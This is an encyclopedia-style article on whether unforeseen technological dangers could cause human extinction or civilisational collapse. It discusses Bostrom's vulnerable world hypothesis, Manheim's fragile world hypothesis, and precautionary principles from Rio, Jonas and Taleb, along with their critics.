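# Extinction and civilisational collapse from technologies whose dangers were not foreseen

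## What it means for a technological danger to be unforeseen

Some writers argue that a new technology could kill everyone, or bring down civilisation, through a danger that nobody identified in time. In that case, nobody could have planned for that particular danger.

Philosophers who study threats to human survival, John Leslie and Nick Bostrom among the earliest, developed the argument that technologies with unforeseen dangers could cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Nobody who makes this argument can give an example of the danger they fear, because a danger that someone can describe is no longer unforeseen. Past surprises and general facts about how science advances can count as evidence, but the case ultimately rests on gaps in what people know.

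### Extinction, collapse and recovery

Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that even a disaster that killed billions would not amount to extinction. Existential catastrophe is a wider term that also covers a permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The usage goes back to Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which counted a risk as existential if the bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

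Civilisational collapse is a large and lasting loss of the institutions, technology and economic capacity that sustain present societies. People survive it, perhaps in great numbers, and their descendants may or may not rebuild. A collapse counts as an existential catastrophe only if they can never rebuild. One reason they might fail, according to Bostrom, is that the most easily exploited coal, oil and minerals may be gone by then. Surviving records of how things worked would help them rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki note that societies might stay reduced for centuries and still be able to recover, and that two disasters with similar losses could have very different outcomes if knowledge and coordination survived only one of them.

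Recovery matters especially for dangers that nobody foresaw, because the survivors of a recoverable collapse can work out what went wrong, and the danger is then known. Irreversible harm, which nobody can later undo without unacceptable sacrifice, leaves no such chance. Bostrom therefore thought that people could not learn to handle existential risks by trial and error, as they had with fires, epidemics and industrial accidents.

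Extinction is also harder to bring about than collapse. Human populations live far apart and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecked global institutions would still need some further mechanism to reach the last survivors. Liu, Lauta and Maas, in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, warn against picturing that mechanism as a single explosive event, since disasters that interact or unfold slowly can also cause extinction. The warning is fair, but it doesn't identify the mechanism, and nobody can identify one for a danger that nobody has described. An unforeseen collapse is therefore more plausible than an unforeseen extinction.

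### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In everyday speech, a risk is any chance of harm. Decision theorists use the word more narrowly, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains. Under *risk*, the person choosing knows the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them, as in roulette. Under *uncertainty*, they know the possible outcomes but have no probabilities for them, or only vague ones. Under *ignorance*, they do not know all the possible outcomes.

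An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference between uncertainty and ignorance. A lake seems to be dying, and its managers could add iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink there. Scientists hold three opinions about what would happen. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. The last column below is an addition to his example and stands for a possibility that none of the scientists has thought of.

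| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Not thought of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | ? |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | ? |

With three columns, this is a case of uncertainty, and decision rules exist for it. Under the maximin rule, the managers choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so they do nothing (−12 against −17). Under the minimax regret rule, they choose the option with the smaller maximum shortfall from the best choice in the same column, so they add the iron (5 against 7). Both rules produce a choice, although the choices differ.

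Neither rule gives a reliable answer once the fourth column is included. Suppose one of its cells holds −1,000 and the other holds 0. A −1,000 in the top row reverses the choice under minimax regret, and a −1,000 in the bottom row reverses the choice under maximin. The managers cannot tell which row it is in, and they may not even know that the column exists.

An unforeseen danger, or "unknown unknown", is one that nobody has imagined. The economist John Kay recalls an underwriter at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, telling him that a Japanese earthquake was no threat to the market because everyone knew one would come, and that "the threat comes from the risks we never imagined". Even a far-fetched danger can be foreseen. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb-builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, as they later knew, but they were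 facing uncertainty rather than an unforeseen danger, because they had named the possibility and could investigate it.

### Three situations under one word

Some dangers are unforeseen because a technology already in use has an effect that nobody has discovered. The ozone hole and nuclear winter were both surprises of this kind. Nobody proposed nuclear winter until almost forty years after the first nuclear weapons. Bostrom describes a smaller, laboratory case in which Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice made a mousepox strain that killed even many vaccinated animals. Monitoring or research may reveal such effects because the evidence already exists.

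Dangers are harder to foresee when nobody has yet conceived of the technology. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Toby Ord in which scientists in 1930 are asked to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would miss most of the ones that now worry people, since nuclear fission was discovered only in 1938 and genetic engineering came in the 1960s. The essay expresses doubt that more thinking about possible sources of danger would help much in such cases. One commenter disagreed, because people had identified dangers from AI and nanotechnology well before either could do serious harm. Those examples show that people can foresee a technology's dangers before it is developed, but somebody had already imagined AI and nanotechnology, whereas Ord's scientists did not know about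 fission.

Some dangers are noticed by a few people and ignored by most. Regulators long disregarded the possibility that asbestos caused lung disease because the link was unproven, and by the time researchers had established it, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. The idea that burning fuel might warm the planet dates from 1896, by Ord's account, but was not widely recognised as a risk until the 1980s. In both cases someone had raised the possibility, but officials lacked either proof they would accept or the will to act without it. Cases like asbestos are a strong reason to listen to early warnings. They provide little evidence about inventions whose danger no one can see, and an argument that counts them as examples of unforeseeable danger overstates its evidence.

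### "Something-we-know-not-what"

John Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996) includes unknown dangers in its catalogue of risks, which the engineer Ronald Bracewell reproduced in his Times Higher Education review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996). Leslie first listed well-recognised risks, such as nuclear war and pollution, and then risks that people often overlook, which he divided into natural and man-made. He ended both groups with "Something-we-know-not-what". The man-made group also includes disaster from some other, unspecified branch of technology that had become crucial to survival.

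*The end is nigh* (Leslie, 1996) combined named dangers with the "doomsday argument", which was Leslie's main reason for pessimism. This argument uses the reader's place in human history to estimate how likely humanity is to end soon. If humanity were to last for millions of years, people alive today would be among an exceptionally early few, whereas if it were to end soon, their position would be ordinary. According to the argument, an early end is therefore more likely than it first seemed. The reasoning does not depend on any particular cause of extinction, so an estimate based on it covers unknown dangers as well as known ones. Many philosophers reject the argument. Bostrom thought that it might be sound in theory but that its conditions do not hold in humanity's actual case.

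He made the case for the unknown entry directly. Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes:

- *Bangs* are sudden extinctions.
- In a *crunch*, human life goes on but humanity never develops further.
- *Shrieks* are futures in which advanced descendants achieve only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a *whimper*, an advanced civilisation slowly loses what people value.

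Each class includes a catch-all, "something unforeseen", because it would be "foolish to be confident" that people have already thought of every significant risk. Among the bangs, which he ranked tentatively by probability, the catch-all is seventh of eleven, below nuclear war and engineered disease and above asteroid impact. It does not include hazards he had considered and dismissed as too unlikely, such as supernovae, because someone had foreseen them.

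His best argument for the entry comes in a passage on physics experiments. Physicists keep discovering strange phenomena, so even if every accelerator disaster that anyone has described is impossible, other, more realistic ones may be possible. This argument that the list is incomplete is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help us estimate how much is missing.

The number of unforeseen dangers also depends on how specific the list of known ones is, because people can foresee a broad category of danger without foreseeing any of the details a planner would need. A commenter on *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* suggested that few dangers would fall outside familiar categories as broad as "AI" or "pandemics", but that many specific mechanisms within them may have gone unnoticed. The essay's author had tried to write a complete taxonomy but gave up after about a dozen categories, which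 were too vague to explain anything.

### What remains possible without a named threat

The claim that nobody can plan for such a danger applies to measures aimed at a specific threat, such as a vaccine against a known virus or a scheme to deflect asteroids, but not to general capacities for responding to disasters. A Canadian official whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca described an "all-hazards plan", in which planners prepare for generic types of disaster and accept that the real one may differ somewhat from what they had in mind. Such a plan works when a new disaster has effects similar to those of past ones, whatever its cause, but a radically new technology might cause a disaster with very different effects.

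*Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser, puts more weight on early detection. It recommends horizon scanning (the systematic search for early signs of new developments) and institutions that can adapt, partly because a dangerous technology may arrive faster than politicians expect.

People can also still set rules for how new things are introduced. *Monochrome swans* (2014), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, offers a simple rule that separates well-understood choices that involve hazards from poorly understood choices, and avoids the latter because nobody can say beforehand how large the loss could be. People can apply this rule without naming what might go wrong, but they have to judge how well they understand a choice.

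### The precautionary principle

The best-known rules of this kind are together called the precautionary principle. They hold that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible harm. In the standard text, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." for delaying cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

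This is the weak reading, which removes an excuse for inaction and limits the duty to measures that are worth their cost. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), a legal scholar's attack on the strong reading, calls versions like this one sensible and close to a truism.

The strong reading puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists endorsed this shift in 1998 at a meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. They also dropped the Rio Declaration's limits, which restricted the principle to serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proponent has to show safety up to some threshold, not prove absolute safety as critics sometimes assume, and the dispute is over where the threshold lies. *Rescuing the Strong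 Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the shift partly because it makes firms responsible for researching the hazards of what they sell.

Between the two readings lies a range. Sunstein borrows a scale from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, with four steps:

- Regulators may act even though the science is uncertain.
- Regulators keep an activity some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
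- Where an activity might do substantial harm, its operators must use the best available technology unless they can show that it poses no appreciable risk.
- Where an activity might do substantial harm, regulators prohibit it unless its supporters can show the same.

Most of these rules apply only once somebody has identified a possible danger. The Rio Declaration applies where there are "threats", and when the European Commission adopted the principle in 2000, it required potentially negative effects to be identified before the principle could be used. The weak reading therefore suits uncertainty about a suspected danger, and would have helped with asbestos, but it gives a regulator no way to act on a danger nobody has thought of. The strong reading comes closer to covering such dangers, because a proponent who must demonstrate safety has to look for hazards and may find some that nobody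 suspected. The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 comes closest. Under the Charter, activities should not proceed when their "potential adverse effects are not fully understood", which, read literally, covers ignorance but also almost everything new.

People who accept that the list of dangers is incomplete disagree sharply about how to respond. In later work, Bostrom argued that some invention may by default destroy any civilisation that makes it, and that only much stronger policing and global governance could prevent this. Defenders of strong precaution want new technologies held back until their makers have shown that they are safe. Advocates of resilience hold that the best protection is being able to absorb a shock from any source, correct the error and recover. Sceptics reply that a danger nobody can describe should not guide policy at all.

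## The view that some invention may destroy any civilisation that makes it

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an idea, a discovery or an invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which is an invention that destroys any civilisation that makes it, either always or unless something unusual prevents it. Bostrom attributed this to luck rather than care. If the urn holds a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually take it out, and they won't be able to put it back because people cannot un-invent things.

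The EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* entry cites an early version of this worry in a speech Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom later added a precise statement of the idea, a classification of the ways it could come true, and an argument about what protection would require.

### Easy nukes

In his main example, Bostrom changes one fact of physics: how hard it is to make a nuclear bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asked what would have happened if it had needed only a battery and a piece of metal between two sheets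 of glass.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists were bound to have the same idea. To persuade them not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. Even if he had won over Einstein and the two of them had persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the government could not have explained the ban without giving the secret away. Some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason, and some of those would have talked. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery themselves.

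The government could then have tried to eliminate the materials, but metal is everywhere, broken glass would have lain about for years, and people would have hidden batteries. Extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and anyone who keeps the forbidden materials is summarily executed. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as the survivors relearn how to make glass and generate electricity.

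For most of this story, the people know exactly what the danger is, but that doesn't save them. The only thing they could not have known beforehand is how hard the bomb would be to make, which nobody knew in the real world in 1933 either.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is his name for the present world order, which he described by three features:

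- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
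- Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom called the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the world's population, and the Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less.

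These losses are enormous but fall well short of existential catastrophe, since a world that had lost 15 per cent of its people might well recover. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wanted to know how bad the default outcome must be before people who distrust surveillance or world government would accept such measures. He noted that a stricter version of the hypothesis could use existential catastrophe as the threshold. Someone can therefore accept the hypothesis as he stated it and still doubt that any invention will end humanity. The hypothesis also does not imply that civilisation is doomed, since people might leave the default condition in time or find a defence that removes the vulnerability.

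### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause devastation. A more destructive technology can meet this definition even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if they could make a pathogen that killed billions in that time, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because one success would be enough.

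In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". Missile submarines helped to keep the peace during the Cold War because an attacker could not expect to find and sink them all, and so would face retaliation. Had submarines been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first would have suffered fairly little damage and the other would have been destroyed, so each would have been afraid to wait.

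In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each gain by doing slight damage. Bostrom imagined a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, in which emissions warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory owner could cause devastation alone, but each would still find it convenient to keep emitting.

In the remaining kind, Type-0, the technology carries a hidden risk, and the default result of discovering the technology is devastation that nobody intended. In Bostrom's example, "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form and destroys the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible. Bostrom thought that if such a disaster did happen, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the calculation.

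Only Type-0 depends on surprise by definition. Bostrom reserved the label for cases in which the people in charge would go ahead even if they were perfectly coordinated, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. If the builders of the first atomic bomb had calculated a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and had tested it anyway, for fear that Germany would build one first, that would have been a Type-2a case, caused by rivalry. The other three kinds can persist even when everybody knows about them, though surprise makes them worse by leaving less time to prepare.

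Evidence about Type-0 dangers is thin. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) surveyed experts on one candidate, vacuum decay, in which the vacuum of space would drop to a lower-energy state and destroy everything the change reached. The experts estimated the probability that an arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger this, deliberately or by accident, assuming that the vacuum is metastable. The mean of the 20 answers was 18.8 per cent, but it reflects hardly anyone's opinion, since 11 experts answered zero. The one who answered 50 per cent called the question pure speculation. The machines that respondents had in mind, such as particle accelerators with the radius of the sun, are far beyond anything people could build. Even a firm estimate for vacuum decay would be little guide to dangers that physicists have not yet identified.

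### Why Bostrom thought lesser measures insufficient

Bostrom considered it unrealistic to avoid the danger by stopping all technological development. He counted scientific ideas, institutional designs and even ideologies as technology, so a complete halt would mean ending almost all inventive activity everywhere. He also thought the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He was more open to giving up particular lines of work. For example, he would discourage laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for easier access to bomb material.

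This selective approach follows his principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies. The principle can be useful even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because the order still matters. For example, it is better to have a vaccine before the virus it protects against.

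Bostrom admitted that the principle "doesn't really make sense" with the urn as he first described it, since the colour of every ball comes as a complete surprise. He therefore gave the balls textures that correlate with their colours, so that someone reaching in gets a clue. There are plenty of clues that bioweapons and uranium enrichment are dangerous. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković proposed mapping the space of possible technologies to find more clues. But if nobody has any clue to a danger, the principle cannot be used to choose which research to slow, and only its advice to build defences that work against many things still applies.

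Even where there are clues, governments may act on them badly. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey a ban on laser enrichment, while North Korea would not. The ban would hold back peaceful uses more than dangerous ones. Broad restrictions may also delay inventions that would provide a defence. Bostrom himself cautioned that the principle gains time but does not solve a lasting vulnerability, such as when destruction remains easier than protection however far technology advances.

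He thought secrecy was at best a stopgap, because others can rediscover what someone has suppressed. Controlling materials works only if they are scarce, and deterrence fails against people who do not mind being caught.

Changing people's motives would do little to reduce the risk. Bostrom estimated that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a new technology. It might be one or thousands, and Bostrom treated each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving a number moves it by only about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the plausible thresholds cover three to six powers of ten, halving the residual removes between a tenth and a twentieth of the cases. Greater altruism would also have little effect on Type-2b dangers. Bostrom guessed that half the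 world's population would take a harmful action if it saved them perhaps 1 per cent of their income. If people became twice as altruistic, the saving required would rise to 2 per cent, which would prevent disaster only where the actual saving was between 1 and 2 per cent.

Extra caution does almost nothing about Type-1 and Type-2b dangers, because they come from what many other people do. It could help with a Type-0 danger if the careful first user is not followed by careless ones. Risk assessment lowers the risk only if somebody acts on the findings.

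### Policing and global governance

Bostrom set these measures aside, which left the two weaknesses in his description of the world order. To deal with Type-1 dangers in general, states would need to be able to stop practically anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrated this with a system he gave a deliberately Orwellian name, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software classifies the wearer's movements and surroundings in real time and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. If the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, he calculated, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP, and the reduction in ordinary crime might more than pay for it.

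Surveillance would not stop states from attacking one another and might make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. For Type-2a dangers, Bostrom wanted a global authority that could forbid every state from using the technology destructively and inspect for compliance. The same authority could force reluctant countries to cut emissions, or to police their own citizens where a single lapse might start a pandemic.

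Bostrom argued that if states wait until a specific danger appears, there may be no time to respond. If a laboratory published a result and a blogger explained how anybody could use it to kill millions, the world would have days or hours to act, but a surveillance system would take years to build. International agreement is even slower. The nuclear powers have disarmed only in part after decades of living with an undisputed danger. Bostrom therefore suggested that states might build the surveillance capacity in advance and leave it mostly unused. Faster invention would presumably leave even less time to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects that a technology explosion would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, though it adds that technology can also protect against such risks.

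This reply works for sudden dangers that people recognise once they appear, but not for Type-0 dangers, which are unforeseen in the strict sense. If the people in charge would go ahead even when perfectly coordinated, a world government would approve the fatal experiment, and police watching for acts that nearly everyone condemns would have no reason to intervene. Bostrom claimed only that policing and governance together would stabilise "most vulnerabilities". He allowed in a note that rulers with great surveillance powers might be more prone to foolish decisions of the Type-0 sort.

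Bostrom also claimed less than many readers have supposed. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thought it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He argued that it gives people a reason to want stronger policing and global governance, roughly in proportion to its probability, but he did not recommend the Panopticon all things considered. He said almost nothing about the drawbacks of such measures because he took them to be well known. He is partly responsible for the misreading, because he wrote in the policy summary at the head of the paper that a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and a reader who stopped there would miss the qualifications. Other critics, including the physicist David Deutsch, reject his comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn.

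### Collapse without a black ball

*The Fragile World Hypothesis* (Manheim, 2020) describes how civilisation could collapse even if every invention were beneficial on its own. New technologies tend to depend on older ones and on each other, which makes civilisation fragile. Manheim proposed that if development continues indefinitely, this fragility will grow until "the possibility of a shock sufficient for complete collapse approaches certainty".

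A simple model shows why depending on many parts is risky. If a system needs all of its N parts, and each part *i* fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N). With 100 parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, the system has about a 63 per cent chance of failing. An old family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and it could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and remote servers, and when one of these fails, neighbouring farms lose it too.

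People often do not know what they depend on. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down. Later research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 per cent of firms' direct suppliers relied on the same supplier one step further back.

Manheim thought that such failures would add up to collapse only under three conditions. First, people must be unable to return to simpler systems because the old equipment and skills have gone. Second, failures must be rare enough for complexity to build up between them. Third, failures must spread from one system to another, or strike many at once through a shared weak point. Because of the second condition, a moderate investment in reliability can make things worse by preventing the small breakdowns that would have revealed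 the problem. Firms are likely to invest only moderately, because a company can lose no more than its own value, while the damage to everyone else can be much larger.

Manheim's hypothesis is closer to the idea of an unforeseen danger than most of Bostrom's typology. He assumed that some weak points stay hard to find, since engineers who could find them all would add backups in the right places. He accepted that the hypothesis fails if this assumption is wrong, if resources become so abundant that systems can easily be made robust, or if new technologies start to favour robustness in every critical system. Computer networks are already an exception because their designers planned for failure, but only for the failures they expected.

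His evidence shows that hidden shared dependence is real and fairly common, but not that collapse is coming. The car industry survived the pigment shortage, and Manheim thought the risk in farming was probably not yet critical. "Approaches certainty" is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because even a small constant yearly risk adds up to near certainty over an indefinite future. The substantial claim is that fragility keeps rising. The EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* entry links the hypothesis to the idea of a "global polycrisis", in which crises in several global systems become entangled and make each other worse.

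The two hypotheses differ most in their remedies. Policing and better motives would not protect a fragile world, because nobody is trying to cause harm. Manheim agreed with Bostrom that restricting technology and global governance could help, but he placed more emphasis on research that makes systems resilient.

### The remedy as a danger

A world government with total surveillance could itself be the catastrophe. The main fear is totalitarian lock-in, a tyranny that nobody can ever remove. Bostrom acknowledged this danger. He wrote that if a pernicious ideology captured such a government, the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way, and that a surveillance system held in reserve would be "turnkey totalitarianism".

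The objection is more serious because Bostrom's threshold includes devastation from which civilisation might recover. A permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, so anyone who risks tyranny to prevent that devastation may be risking an irreversible loss to avoid a terrible but recoverable one. The case for taking that risk is stronger if the black ball would kill everyone, but his hypothesis does not require that.

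*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* supports this point with historical examples. By its figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge nearly 20 per cent of their own country's. Neither reached Bostrom's global threshold, but states have come closer to it than any inventor acting alone. A world state would have to crush dissent to stay in power, and if 15 per cent of people resisted, killing them would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. It would also have reason to seek black balls as weapons for keeping that power. The essay is less convincing where it argues that vaccines or protective equipment could replace surveillance. If they were ready in time, the pathogen would not make devastation extremely likely, and so would not be a Type-1 vulnerability.

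Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the idea of securing "humanity". Whoever acts in humanity's name has to decide what it is and what its safety requires, so a dominant group's interests may end up "posing as humanity". They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which is only a condition that makes later harm possible. Emergency powers against a threat can lapse when the threat has gone, but powers against an unforeseen danger have no such end point, because nobody could ever show that the danger had passed.

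Ćirković argued that surveillance would create a vicious circle, because repression breeds people who hate the world enough to destroy it. Creeping totalitarianism would therefore enlarge the apocalyptic residual that the surveillance was supposed to contain. His leading example is the fictional Ye Wenjie, who invites an alien invasion in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* after Red Guards murder her father. The mechanism is plausible, but Bostrom's arithmetic limits its importance. If halving the residual removes only 5 or 10 per cent of Type-1 risk, doubling it should add only about as much, so repression would have to multiply such people many times over before the added risk outweighed the protection from surveillance.

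Bostrom replied that designers could build in safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system operates and showing officials only the information they need. He added that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more brutal one begun in panic, and that even if the risk of tyranny rose overall, it might be worth accepting. All of this may be right, but he offered no example of an institution that has held so much power safely, and he conceded that whether the safeguards would work in practice needed further study.

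Ćirković, despite his own worries, thought that Hobson and Corry had misunderstood Bostrom. He argued that Bostrom's measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat. This defence is fair only when people can judge the threat. They cannot judge a danger they have not foreseen, so requiring surveillance to be proportionate would set no upper limit on it.

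Smaller steps are less disputed. Bostrom suggested starting with background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accepts that moderate international policing might restrain the most obvious technological risks. These steps carry much less risk of tyranny, but they help only in fields where somebody already suspects a danger.

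## The view that new technology should wait until its safety is shown

Defenders of strong precaution would make developers show that an invention is safe before anyone uses it widely. They hold that the less anyone knows about what a technology could do, the stronger the case for holding it back. They would step in earlier than policing and global governance, which restrain people who would misuse an invention.

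### Giving the worse forecast priority

Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher, set out the ethical case in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that the effects of human actions used to stay close in time and space, but modern technology affects the distant future and the whole biosphere, often irreversibly. People therefore have a duty to act in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". To meet that duty, he proposed a "heuristics of fear", by which people should heed forecasts of catastrophe when forecasts disagree and human survival is at stake.

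Hans Jonas's view is more demanding than the Rio Declaration. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) explains that lawmakers treat precautionary measures as provisional and expect to adjust them as the science improves, whereas Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away. Jonas also gave probability little weight, because he thought the possibility of the worst case was enough to justify caution.

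The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people who always discount reassuring evidence will end up with distorted beliefs. Other philosophers give what seems a good answer. They say that while scientists are looking for the truth, regulators are trying to prevent harm and can act on the worse forecast without believing it.

Jonas also expected people to mock alarmists whose predicted disasters never came. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his reply: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". This is a fair defence of any single warning, but a warning that averts a disaster is hard to tell from a false alarm, and the record of false alarms affects how much weight the next warning deserves.

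Jonas's rule has a more basic problem with unforeseen dangers, because it ranks forecasts and nobody has made a pessimistic forecast of these dangers. The French philosopher Dupuy, in *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, found a paradox in Jonas's position. Technology is so powerful that people must anticipate its consequences, yet the processes it sets off are so complex that they can't, and nobody has a duty to do the impossible. By Guillaume's account, Jonas wanted people to imagine and fear what they could not know. That is a sensible way to search for dangers and may identify some that were unforeseen, but it does nothing about those that nobody imagines.

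### Ruin and repeated gambles

Nassim Taleb, who studies extreme events, the philosopher Rupert Read and three co-authors reached a similar position from probability theory in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They limited precaution to what they called ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, and accepted ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harm. They argued that if people suspect an action could cause ruin, its proponents should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

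Taleb and colleagues argued mainly that small risks of ruin add up when they are repeated. Each gamble may look reasonable on its own, but a gambler who loses everything cannot play on. If each gamble carries an independent chance *p* of ruin, the chance of ruin somewhere in *n* gambles is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 1-in-1,000 chance taken 1,000 times, that is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. After 3,000 gambles it is about 95 per cent. With the smaller chance that Taleb and colleagues used, 1 in 10,000, the total still reaches about 63 per cent after 10,000 gambles. They concluded that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

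The conclusion holds only if the risks stay roughly constant or shrink slowly. If the first gamble carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin and each later one carries half the chance of the one before, the total never exceeds 0.2 per cent. A civilisation that learned fast enough could keep taking risks and would probably survive. It is also unclear how many inventions carry any chance of ruin. Most presumably carry none, but when the danger is unforeseen nobody can tell which ones do.

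Taleb and colleagues also argued that ruin is infinitely harmful because the loss is permanent, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. But if any chance of ruin is infinitely bad, a one-in-a-million chance is as bad as an even chance, and there is no way to choose between two options that both carry some risk of it. They treated everyday natural risks as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, but new technologies have no such record. Treating the harm as enormous but finite would avoid this problem and still support nearly all their claims.

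Taleb and colleagues' most useful idea for unforeseen dangers is a test that doesn't require anyone to name the danger. Scientists can often tell from how a system is connected whether harm from a technology could spread everywhere, even if they don't know what the harm would be. Taleb and colleagues applied the test to nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Researchers have studied the harm from reactors extensively, and it stays local if there are few enough reactors. Modified crops can cross with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two, and by 2014 almost 90 per cent of American corn was genetically modified. Taleb and colleagues therefore wanted severe limits on the crops, without basing the case on any particular harm. They accepted traditional breeding because it changes plants slowly and its mistakes die out locally.

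This test would have flagged the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, since they drift through the whole atmosphere. It would probably have missed Bostrom's "easy nukes", because nuclear physics in 1933 was done in a few laboratories and the danger would have come from the spread of an idea. A positive result also shows only that any harm could spread everywhere, and many harmless products would test positive too.

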